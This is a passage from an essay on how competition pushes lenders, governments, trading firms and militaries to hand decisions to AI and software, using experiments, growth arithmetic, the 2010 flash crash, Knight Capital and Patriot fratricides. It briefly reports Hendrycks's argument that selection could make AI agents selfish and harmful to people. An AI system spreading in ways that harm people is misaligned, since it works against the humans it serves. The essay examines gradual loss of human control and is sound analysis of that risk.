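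A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than €1 only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 and appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

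| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses between the second row and the third, as the theory predicts. Six groups in the second row were not certain to avoid the loss, but each still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. Every group in the third row suffered the loss. Most students pledged what they meant to give when the range was narrow, but used pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute when it was wide.

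According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

These are the clearest experimental cases of accurate information solving a collective action problem without an enforced agreement. But the information that mattered was where the danger began. The economist warns the ten lenders about what they stand to lose, without saying how many of them can delegate before people lose control for good. If a regulator could show that the industry needed at least six lenders with working loan officers to keep its judgement, the sixth would know that this depended on it. Loss of control may have no such sharp limit, or one that nobody can locate.

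The severity of the harm does matter, because a larger loss makes each chip more valuable. With the widest range, however, cooperation is an equilibrium under the formula only if the loss is at least €95, more than six times the loss in the experiment.

### What the models take for granted

Many race models predict too little safety, but they share assumptions and the later ones build on the earlier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. The models all assume that caution reduces a competitor's speed or performance. In some of the work that organisations might delegate, human review improves decisions by more than it costs, so there is no such trade-off and a firm can be careful out of self-interest.

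The models also assume that players know the risks, so the models cannot show how much real-world racing comes from ignorance that a truthful warning could correct.

Many of the models award a single prize to whoever finishes first. Lenders, by contrast, compete for thousands of applicants, and a slightly faster lender may win only slightly more of them. Such a market resembles a race with low decisiveness, where publishing what rivals can do is more likely to reduce the risk than to raise it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout and need not finish first, but they always know exactly where the safety threshold is. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they were unsure where their threshold was, so real firms may find pacing harder than Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

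Most of these models describe players who work out their best choice. Han and colleagues instead model a population of developers who mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. In their dilemma zone, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. This happens without any developer having to weigh the danger.

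## How competition selects organisations that delegate

Delegation can spread through an industry even if no organisation copies another or changes its policy. Suppose lenders that let AI decide make 5% of all loans, and the managers of every other lender believe the economist's warning and will never delegate. If the automated lenders grow faster than the others, AI will decide a larger share of loans each year.

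*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes competitive selection from a race to the bottom, in which conscientious competitors lower their standards to keep up. Under competitive selection, they may keep their standards but lose ground to less scrupulous rivals.

The speed of selection depends on the difference in growth rates. At a 5% share, automated lending is one nineteenth the size of human lending. If it grows 10% faster, that ratio rises by a tenth each year, and the two are equal after about 31 years, since 1.1³¹ ≈ 19.

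| Yearly advantage in relative growth | Years from a 5% share to half the market | Years from a 0.5% share to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 296 | 532 |
| 10% | 31 | 56 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 |

A warning might convince nine tenths of the automated lenders to go back to loan officers, which would cut automated lenders' share of the market from 5% to 0.5%. With a 10% advantage, the rest would still reach half the market, but 25 years later than without the warning. The warning would stop selection only if it persuaded every automated lender and every newcomer.

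Organisations that don't delegate can lose their majority even while they grow. If human lending grows 3% a year and automated lending grows 13.3%, the human lenders will be two and a half times their original size when the automated lenders catch up.

Copying makes the process much faster. If 5% of the remaining human lending also switches to AI each year, the process takes under nine years instead of 31. Switching at that rate with no growth advantage would take between 12 and 13 years. So when the advantage is modest, copying can matter more than growth, and managers can decide not to copy.

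### Success without foresight

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets sort firms by their results, regardless of what managers know or intend. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of them chose it for its petrol.

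In another of Alchian's examples, which is closer to delegation, wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he will not change his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour even if every businessman keeps his word. Similarly, a survey in which every lender promised to keep its loan officers would be a poor guide to how the industry will make loans in 20 years.

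Alchian's argument is weaker than it may sound, because firms can survive on less than the largest possible profit, and the market can select only among practices that some firm has tried. Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A few spectacular successes among thousands of automated start-ups could likewise be due to luck.

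Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes the routines that firms carry forward from one year to the next. Routines are settled ways of doing things, such as how a lender checks an applicant's income. In their model, the most profitable firms have the most earnings to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

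That model holds prices fixed. Blume and Easley found that if prices respond to which firms are growing, a firm's profitability depends on who else is in the market, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. For example, automated lenders that underestimate the risk of default could undercut careful lenders for years before the bad loans come due. The spread of delegation would therefore not prove that it was the better way to lend.

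### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes that biologists generally accept these conditions but disagree about how widely they apply, mostly because of the role of random drift, which resembles the luck of Borel's coin-tossers.

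In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the conditions for natural selection to AI agents. Agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy the useful ones. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks once an AI system has gone months or years without needing correction. He also expects competitors to overtake any company or country that resists. He argues separately that selection will make the agents themselves selfish, meaning that they will spread in ways that harm people. The claim about competition doesn't depend on this, since a firm could outgrow its rivals by delegating to well-behaved AI.

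Selection requires variation, and firms vary in how much they delegate. Upstart automates nearly all of its lending, while most American banks still have people approve small-business loans.

Firms also largely meet the condition of resemblance. They have no offspring, but Hendrycks points out that selection requires only that each version resemble the last, and a firm's routines usually last from year to year. Delegation to AI may last longer than most routines because of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over loan assessment, fewer of them will train for it and fewer firms will pay for the training, so a lender that later wants to return to human assessors will find few to hire. Klarna's return to recruiting staff shows that firms can still reverse delegation while trained people are available.

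The third condition is much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect delegating firms to grow faster. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. But these reasons do not show how large the advantage is or whether it outweighs the mistakes.

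### Do firms that use AI grow faster?

Strong firms tend to adopt AI first, so a simple comparison between users and non-users exaggerates AI's benefits. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Yet about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's employment or labour productivity in the past three years, so it is unlikely to have made most of those firms productive.

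In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They used a language model to search 13,331 listed companies' earnings calls with analysts for evidence that each company was using AI. A company counted as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such evidence. Adopters were already larger and growing faster before they adopted AI, so Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 of them with similar companies in the same sector that never became adopters. They compared growth before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

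| Adopters' yearly growth relative to their matches | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 points lower | 0.7 points higher, but not distinguishable from zero |
| Employment | no clear difference | 0.7 points lower |
| Revenue per employee | 1.4 points lower | 1.6 points higher, borderline |

How quickly growth selects for adopters depends on how much faster their revenue grows. With an advantage of 0.7 percentage points a year, adopters would take about 400 years to go from 5% to half of a market. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 2.4 points, they would take more than 120 years. The true advantage could be larger, since some companies counted as non-adopters may use AI without mentioning it to analysts. After ChatGPT's release, profit margins also rose by about two points more at adopters than at non-adopters, which could finance faster growth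 later. But their margins were already diverging before adoption, so AI may not be the cause.

Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a study of over 12,000 European companies, in which AI raised labour productivity by 4% without short-term job losses. A one-time gain of this size has much less effect than a yearly advantage. If it also raised sales by 4%, automated lenders with 5% of the market would move to 5.2% and stay there. To gain more share, they would have to reinvest the extra profit or keep improving faster than their rivals.

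The benefits of adopting AI may take time to appear. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions, and that revenue gains probably lagged behind productivity. The economist Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied about 30,000 manufacturers and found that adopters' productivity fell at first. According to KSL's *If AI doesn't kill your company, it will make it stronger*, adopters that survived the upheaval later did better on sales growth, productivity and employment. Comparing only survivors, however, leaves out the firms that adoption helped to ruin. Older firms generally did not recover, so AI may spread partly because younger firms replace them.

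None of these studies isolates delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that the figure was just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026. Yotzov and colleagues found a far higher figure, 69%, across their four countries. They suggest that the Census survey's respondents, who are typically not executives, may know less about their firms' use of AI.

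A firm that uses AI to draft letters has not delegated a decision. In the Census survey, two thirds of firms using AI said it only augmented their workers' tasks, and 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts. Firms that used AI more broadly performed better commercially, but the correlation does not establish whether the broader use or the better performance came first.

A better test would compare lenders whose AI approves loans with similar lenders that use the same system only for advice. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that delegating firms outgrow holdouts is plausible but unproven. The current figures may understate future effects, because most come from firms using much weaker AI than the best models of late 2026.

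### States that copy their rivals

Kenneth Waltz applied a similar argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so a state that falls behind risks defeat, and states tend to copy the military practices of the most successful. Today, conquest rarely eliminates states the way bankruptcy eliminates firms, so successful practices spread among states mainly through copying.

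The spread of the Prussian mass army to South America shows how copying works. A mass army trains conscripts briefly and then returns them to civilian life as reserves, so a country can quickly mobilise far more soldiers than it employs in peacetime. Although Chile had won the War of the Pacific against Peru and Bolivia, it hired German officers from 1885 to rebuild its army. *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos, 2007) describes how Chile imported Prussia's system wholesale, including conscription, officer training and staff organisation. Its neighbours then had to compare their own armies with Chile's.

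Argentina kept its old army for about a decade, even though it was among the richest countries in the world. Resende-Santos's *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (2007) notes that lack of money was not the reason. In 1896 the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that the country could no longer improvise an army as it had in the past. Chile introduced conscription in 1900, and Argentina followed in 1901.

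Chile brought about this change without having to defeat Argentina. Its reforms made it more dangerous for Argentina not to reform, and Argentina's leaders responded. The outcome therefore depended on what they believed about Chile, and they could have made a different choice or acted later. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) observes that states do not always copy the leading powers promptly or uniformly.

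Argentina's leaders may also have overestimated Chile's army. According to a review in the *Handbook of Latin American Studies*, *The grand illusion*, a history of the German mission, argues convincingly that the Chilean army looked Prussian but was badly fed, poorly equipped and corrupt. Ibarrola Zamora, in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra*, argues that Chile's reform plans of the late 1880s set aside the first Prussian measures of its German adviser, Emil Körner. If these historians are right, accurate information about Chile's army might have reduced the pressure on Argentina to match it. A government today could make the same mistake by automating its forces in response to a rival's announcements.

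*Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (Far Outliers, 2009), a blog post about a review of Resende-Santos's book, notes that civilian governments introduced the copied changes, but the changes weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run. This resembles the worry about delegation to AI, although the civilian leaders may not have seen the danger at the time.

### Why governments automate administration

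A tax office has no competitor that can take its taxpayers, and a slow benefits agency rarely exposes a country to invasion. Competitive selection therefore explains little about why governments automate administration, and the wish to save money and staff time explains more.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automatically calculated welfare debts from averaged income data, using simple arithmetic, not AI. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand, and the government expected the change to save money. Under the scheme, the government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

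In May 2025 the British government said that Consult, an AI tool that sorts public responses to consultations by theme, could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth about £20 million. Sorting responses is a modest form of delegation, but it can affect which objections a minister hears about.

AI-written submissions could add to the pressure on governments to delegate, because people can now produce applications and complaints much faster than officials can read them. So far there is little evidence that this is the main reason governments delegate, and they can respond in other ways. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, noted that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in one round, and warned that AI tools made such numbers possible. It limited each lead researcher to six applications a year instead of handing the assessment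 to AI.

Rivalry is a more common justification for adopting AI in defence than in civilian government. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to preserve their global pre-eminence. For civilian government, it mainly promises greater efficiency.

Because of this difference, a government that learns an automated system is making mistakes can return to human officials without losing citizens to a faster competitor, though it will have to pay the officials. Australia abandoned Robodebt's method of calculating debts in 2019, after legal challenges. This took about four years, but competition with another government did not cause the delay.

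### What weakens selection

Alchian's argument applies only where firms have competitors. The economist Stephen Enke, whom Blume and Easley quote, likewise expected only the best-run firms to survive where firms compete actively, but not where each has its own monopoly. A monopoly lender could keep its loan officers for decades as long as it covered its costs. A state bank may not even need to do that, since taxpayers can fund its losses. Both may still delegate to save money, but no competitor will drive them out of business if they refuse.

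Patient investors can protect a holdout in a competitive market. In Nelson and Winter's model, a firm grows by reinvesting its earnings, but owners who value human judgement could accept lower profits or put in more money. Blume and Easley describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's finding that maximising a firm's expected profits does not maximise its chance of survival. A profit-maximising firm pays out so much in dividends that a run of losses can eventually bankrupt it. A less profitable holdout with larger reserves might survive longer.

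Investors who overestimate AI can also strengthen selection for delegation. They may finance automated lenders that lose money on every loan, and until the funding ran out, those lenders could take customers from profitable competitors that had not automated.

Customers who want human service limit how far delegation can spread. If borrowers responsible for a fifth of all lending will pay enough extra for a human loan officer, automated lenders cannot take more than 80% of the market, however fast they grow. This limit is fairly secure if borrowers prefer talking to a person, but weaker if they pay to preserve society's ability to judge loans, because each borrower bears the extra cost while everyone shares the benefit.

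*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of competing families of AI systems. People can favour systems that benefit humans, but identifying those systems takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who make no effort do better than those who do, and people stop favouring the beneficial systems.

Regulation can remove the variation that selection needs. If every lender must have a person approve each loan, none can grow faster by leaving that person out, although some may still give the person less time. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent selection, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale. In Lo and Zhao's model, restrictions on AI systems can establish behaviour that benefits people, but that behaviour gradually erodes once the restrictions are lifted unless people continue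 to reward it.

Finally, firms that delegate badly can collapse. Selection depends on growth over good and bad years together, so a practice that costs money in normal times can still spread if it protects against disaster. Lo and Zhao show this for AI systems that share software and infrastructure and can therefore all fail at once. A family of systems that uses some of its resources to help people grows more slowly in normal years but can do better in the long run if people restore the helpful systems first after a failure.

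Loan officers could give a holdout similar insurance. With a 10% yearly advantage, automated lending grows 2.6-fold relative to human lending in ten years. A shared failure once a decade that destroyed 61% of the automated lenders' business would cancel that gain. If automated lenders failed separately, the holdouts would benefit less, because other automated lenders could take over the customers. A failure after the last holdout had closed would leave borrowers with no experienced loan officers to turn to.

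## Trading at machine speed

Financial exchanges went through competitive delegation long before lenders did. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Software now does this work in nearly every large market. Most of it follows rules that programmers wrote in advance and is much simpler than recent AI, but it makes decisions that traders used to make. Firms have to keep making their software faster because their rivals do.

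### Why a continuous market rewards the fastest

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. Firms called market makers post offers both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. In a continuous market, traders can send orders and cancellations at any moment, and the exchange processes them one at a time in the order they arrive.

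Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell shares at $100.02 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps, and the fund's shares become worth $100.10. The offer is stale, and until the market maker cancels it, the first firm to reach the exchange can buy at $100.02 and gain 8 cents a share. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a message arrives). If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms that react, its cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first. Market makers pass these losses on to investors by widening their spreads, the gaps between their buying and selling prices.

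All ten firms see the same public price at the same time. One of them still profits because the exchange processes messages one at a time.

Suppose such openings are worth 100 a year in total, and ten equally fast firms get 10 each. A faster connection costs 6. A firm that buys one alone wins every race and keeps 94. If all ten buy one, they are equally fast again and keep 4 each. A firm that doesn't buy one when others do gets nothing. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) reaches the same result in a formal model. One of its examples is a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

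A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button after seeing a signal. A market maker that required a trader's approval for each cancellation would lose every race. People can decide beforehand how the software should respond to a price jump and can switch it off afterwards, but they cannot take part in each decision. A slow lender, by contrast, can still make an offer to applicants who are willing to wait.

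### Measuring the race

Budish and colleagues compared the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago with that of the largest fund tracking the index in New York. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Even in 2005, a typical opportunity ended before a person could have reacted. Yet the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points for each unit traded. Competition changed who collected this profit but didn't reduce it, because the profit depends on how far the price has moved rather than how fast the winner trades.

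This was only one pair of assets, and ordinary market data could not show how common such races were, because a firm that arrives too late to take a stale offer does not change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, instead used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the record, which covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer almost simultaneously and at least one succeeded and one failed.

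The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. About 22% of trading volume took place in races, and six firms won 82% of them.

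An average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that all the races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year. They extrapolated this to around $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The global figure is rough because it scales up nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. They also estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

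Later research suggests that these races also happen outside London. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, also arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data cannot confirm it because they omit failed attempts. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) describes a speed advantage that traders could buy. In 2015 and 2016, subscribers to American exchanges' private data feeds saw new prices within tens of microseconds, while the public feed took about 1,128 microseconds. The public feed has since become faster.

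Faster trading does not always harm investors. According to research discussed in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a faster exchange also lets market makers update stale offers sooner, and spreads widen only if news arrives often compared with ordinary traders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The crash began in the E-mini, a widely traded future on the S&P 500. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' official report at length.

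| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, and CME's system automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
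| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini's price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

People had decided to sell and had chosen a rule for the software to follow. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which compares this to a game of hot potato. These traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. At 9%, their trading alone would have allowed the software to sell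 about 2,400 more contracts.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Over the four days studied, these traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The traders could have done so without changing their pattern, because a pattern that is harmless on a quiet day can deepen a fall when one seller is very large. The sale may not have been the only cause, since American prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders without intending to fill them.

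### Knight Capital, August 2012

Ordinary programs interacted badly in the flash crash, whereas at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, the firm's own program failed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened.

Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted completed trades and determined when the function should stop, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

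From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started filling customers' orders but could not detect when they were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

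Knight's senior staff were on the loop, watching a risk monitor, and saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitor did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was not connected to the system that sent orders, so the system kept sending them after the position passed the limit. Staff tried to fix the fault while the firm was still trading, and made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

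A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with the trading firm Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight bore most of the loss itself, so other firms had a selfish reason to check their own systems. In the speed race, by contrast, market makers can pass the cost on to investors.

### Automatic pauses and limits

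CME's five-second pause in the flash crash was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. CME Group (2010) said this let buyers return and led to the recovery. The timing supports this account, although a single case cannot show what would have happened without the pause. Five seconds is a million times as long as a five-microsecond race, but barely long enough for a person to read a screen. The pause therefore gave software and traders a chance to respond without requiring any human decision.

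Individual shares had no uniform pause of this kind, and many traded at absurd prices even after the E-mini had stabilised. Within weeks, the SEC was working with exchanges on rules to pause trading in a single share after a large move. In a statement on the regulators' preliminary findings, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had called for "deep breath mechanisms".

Circuit breakers have since worked imperfectly. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares. In December 2018, CME paused share-index futures several times for ten seconds each during a sharp fall. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports the exchange's view that the pauses prevented a worse fall.

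Preventing Knight's failure required a different safeguard, automatic checks that block a bad order before it reaches the market. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring such checks, and the rule was in force when Knight failed. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. A simple comparison of the orders entering Knight's router with those leaving it could have detected the fault. With such a check, people decide in advance what the software may do, and the software enforces the limit faster than they could.

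### Delays and batch auctions

Neither safeguard ends the race for speed. IEX, an American exchange, weakens the race by delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which is too short for a person to notice. During the delay, IEX can update the prices of resting offers that are set to follow the wider market, so a sniper with a lead of 10 microseconds arrives after the price has changed. But traders who want speed can use other exchanges, and in its early years IEX handled only about 2 to 3% of American share trading.

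Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then complete all the trades at a single price. A firm with a five-microsecond lead would benefit only if news arrived in the last five microseconds of that interval, a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Otherwise, the market maker would also have time to cancel its offer. If it failed to cancel, rival buyers would bid the price up from $100.02 towards $100.10, so the fastest buyer would not get the shares cheaply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, this amounts to making a small lead much less decisive.

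Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would end a wasteful competition between machines, but people still could not make the decisions, because that interval is too short for a person to approve a trade.

Major exchanges had not adopted frequent auctions by 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. Researchers are still exploring frequent auctions for newer markets. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, for example, models one-second auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain.

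### Why a documented race continued

Trading firms and regulators had ample warning about the race for speed. The firms were paying for the cables, so they knew about the race before any economist described it. Budish and colleagues sent the CFTC their analysis with a letter recommending batch auctions, and in 2016 Budish urged the SEC to consider them.

The firms could all gain from a truce on spending, but batch auctions would also eliminate the profits they are racing for. In the ten-firm example, each firm gets 4 from the race and would get 10 from a truce, but it would get nothing from these openings under batch auctions. So even firms that regret the cost of speed have reason to oppose batch auctions. Exchanges have a similar reason, because they make money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* attributes established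 exchanges' refusal to adopt batch auctions to this income.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all this costs investors about 42 pence per £10,000 traded, and they say that households need not worry about it when saving for retirement. Large funds have more at stake, but even they lose little on each trade.

Regulators, who could have imposed a common rule, also lacked a good measure of the problem for years. Critics called the market rigged, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and neither side could show how large it was. Aquilina and colleagues largely settled that question, but the race continued. This is good evidence that accurate information does not stop the competitors, but weaker evidence about regulators, who may respond differently to a danger that costs people more than pennies. After the flash crash, which was sudden, visible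 and costly, regulators soon introduced single-share pauses.

### How far the precedent reaches

Delegation to trading software also brought large benefits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, according to work cited by Aquilina and colleagues. This was before traders competed over microseconds, which suggests investors could have had most of the benefit without the later race.

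People have also kept more control than the speed of trading might suggest. They choose strategies, set limits and can switch systems off. Unlike rival armed forces, traders also operate under an exchange that can halt all of them at once. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

AI systems that need seconds or minutes to reason are too slow to compete in microseconds, but they could take over some of the decisions that people still make, such as choosing strategies, adjusting limits or deciding when to stop trading. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that trading agents in most electronic markets observe the same prices, trade history, public information and rules. If many of them used similar models, they might also draw the same conclusions and sell together. A firm that let an agent choose how to carry out a $4 billion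 sale would be delegating the kind of decision that people made badly on 6 May 2010.

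## Decision speed in war

Reacting too slowly loses a trading firm money, but in war it can sink a ship. Officers usually discuss speed in terms that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist, developed from the 1970s onwards.

Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, while the enemy pilot goes through the same steps. If one pilot finishes first, the other responds to a situation that no longer exists and has to begin again with less time and a more confused picture. Boyd called this getting inside the opponent's cycle.

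An army may gain nothing from acting faster until it is fast enough to beat a deadline. Suppose an enemy gun drives off five minutes after each shot, and a battery needs ten minutes from noticing the shot to landing shells on the gun's position. The battery can destroy the gun if it cuts its time to four minutes, but cutting it to six achieves nothing. If the remaining two minutes are an officer's check of the target, keeping the check makes the time saved elsewhere useless. If the battery does reach four minutes, the enemy may learn to drive off after three.

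Boyd gave most weight to orientation, since a force that misreads the situation only makes its mistakes sooner by deciding faster. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a similar loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if the intervention is mistimed. Commanders need such a loop to control their own weapons. If the weapons complete a cycle in two seconds and the commander needs two minutes, the commander is as far behind the weapons as an equally slow enemy would be.

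### Ships and missile batteries

Navies delegated early because missiles that fly just above the sea leave crews little time to react. Such a missile comes over a typical ship's radar horizon about 28 kilometres away and arrives in a little over 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds at 900. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that American warships have carried since around 1980, can therefore find, track and shoot at a missile by itself. Aegis, the system that runs the defences of larger American warships, has an automatic mode that fires under conditions the crew set beforehand. In both cases the crew are on the loop and can switch the weapon off.

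These defences have caused little controversy, partly because they mostly shoot at missiles and protect a small area. But during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a battery of Patriot, an American ground-based system, classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if this crew had waited.

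Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). An officer responding to what looked like a ballistic missile ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, though no one had intended to fire. In the earlier incident, the crew had approved the shot but could not assess it.

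People in the loop also make such mistakes on their own. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Sailors had reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing.

### Drones that finish the attack

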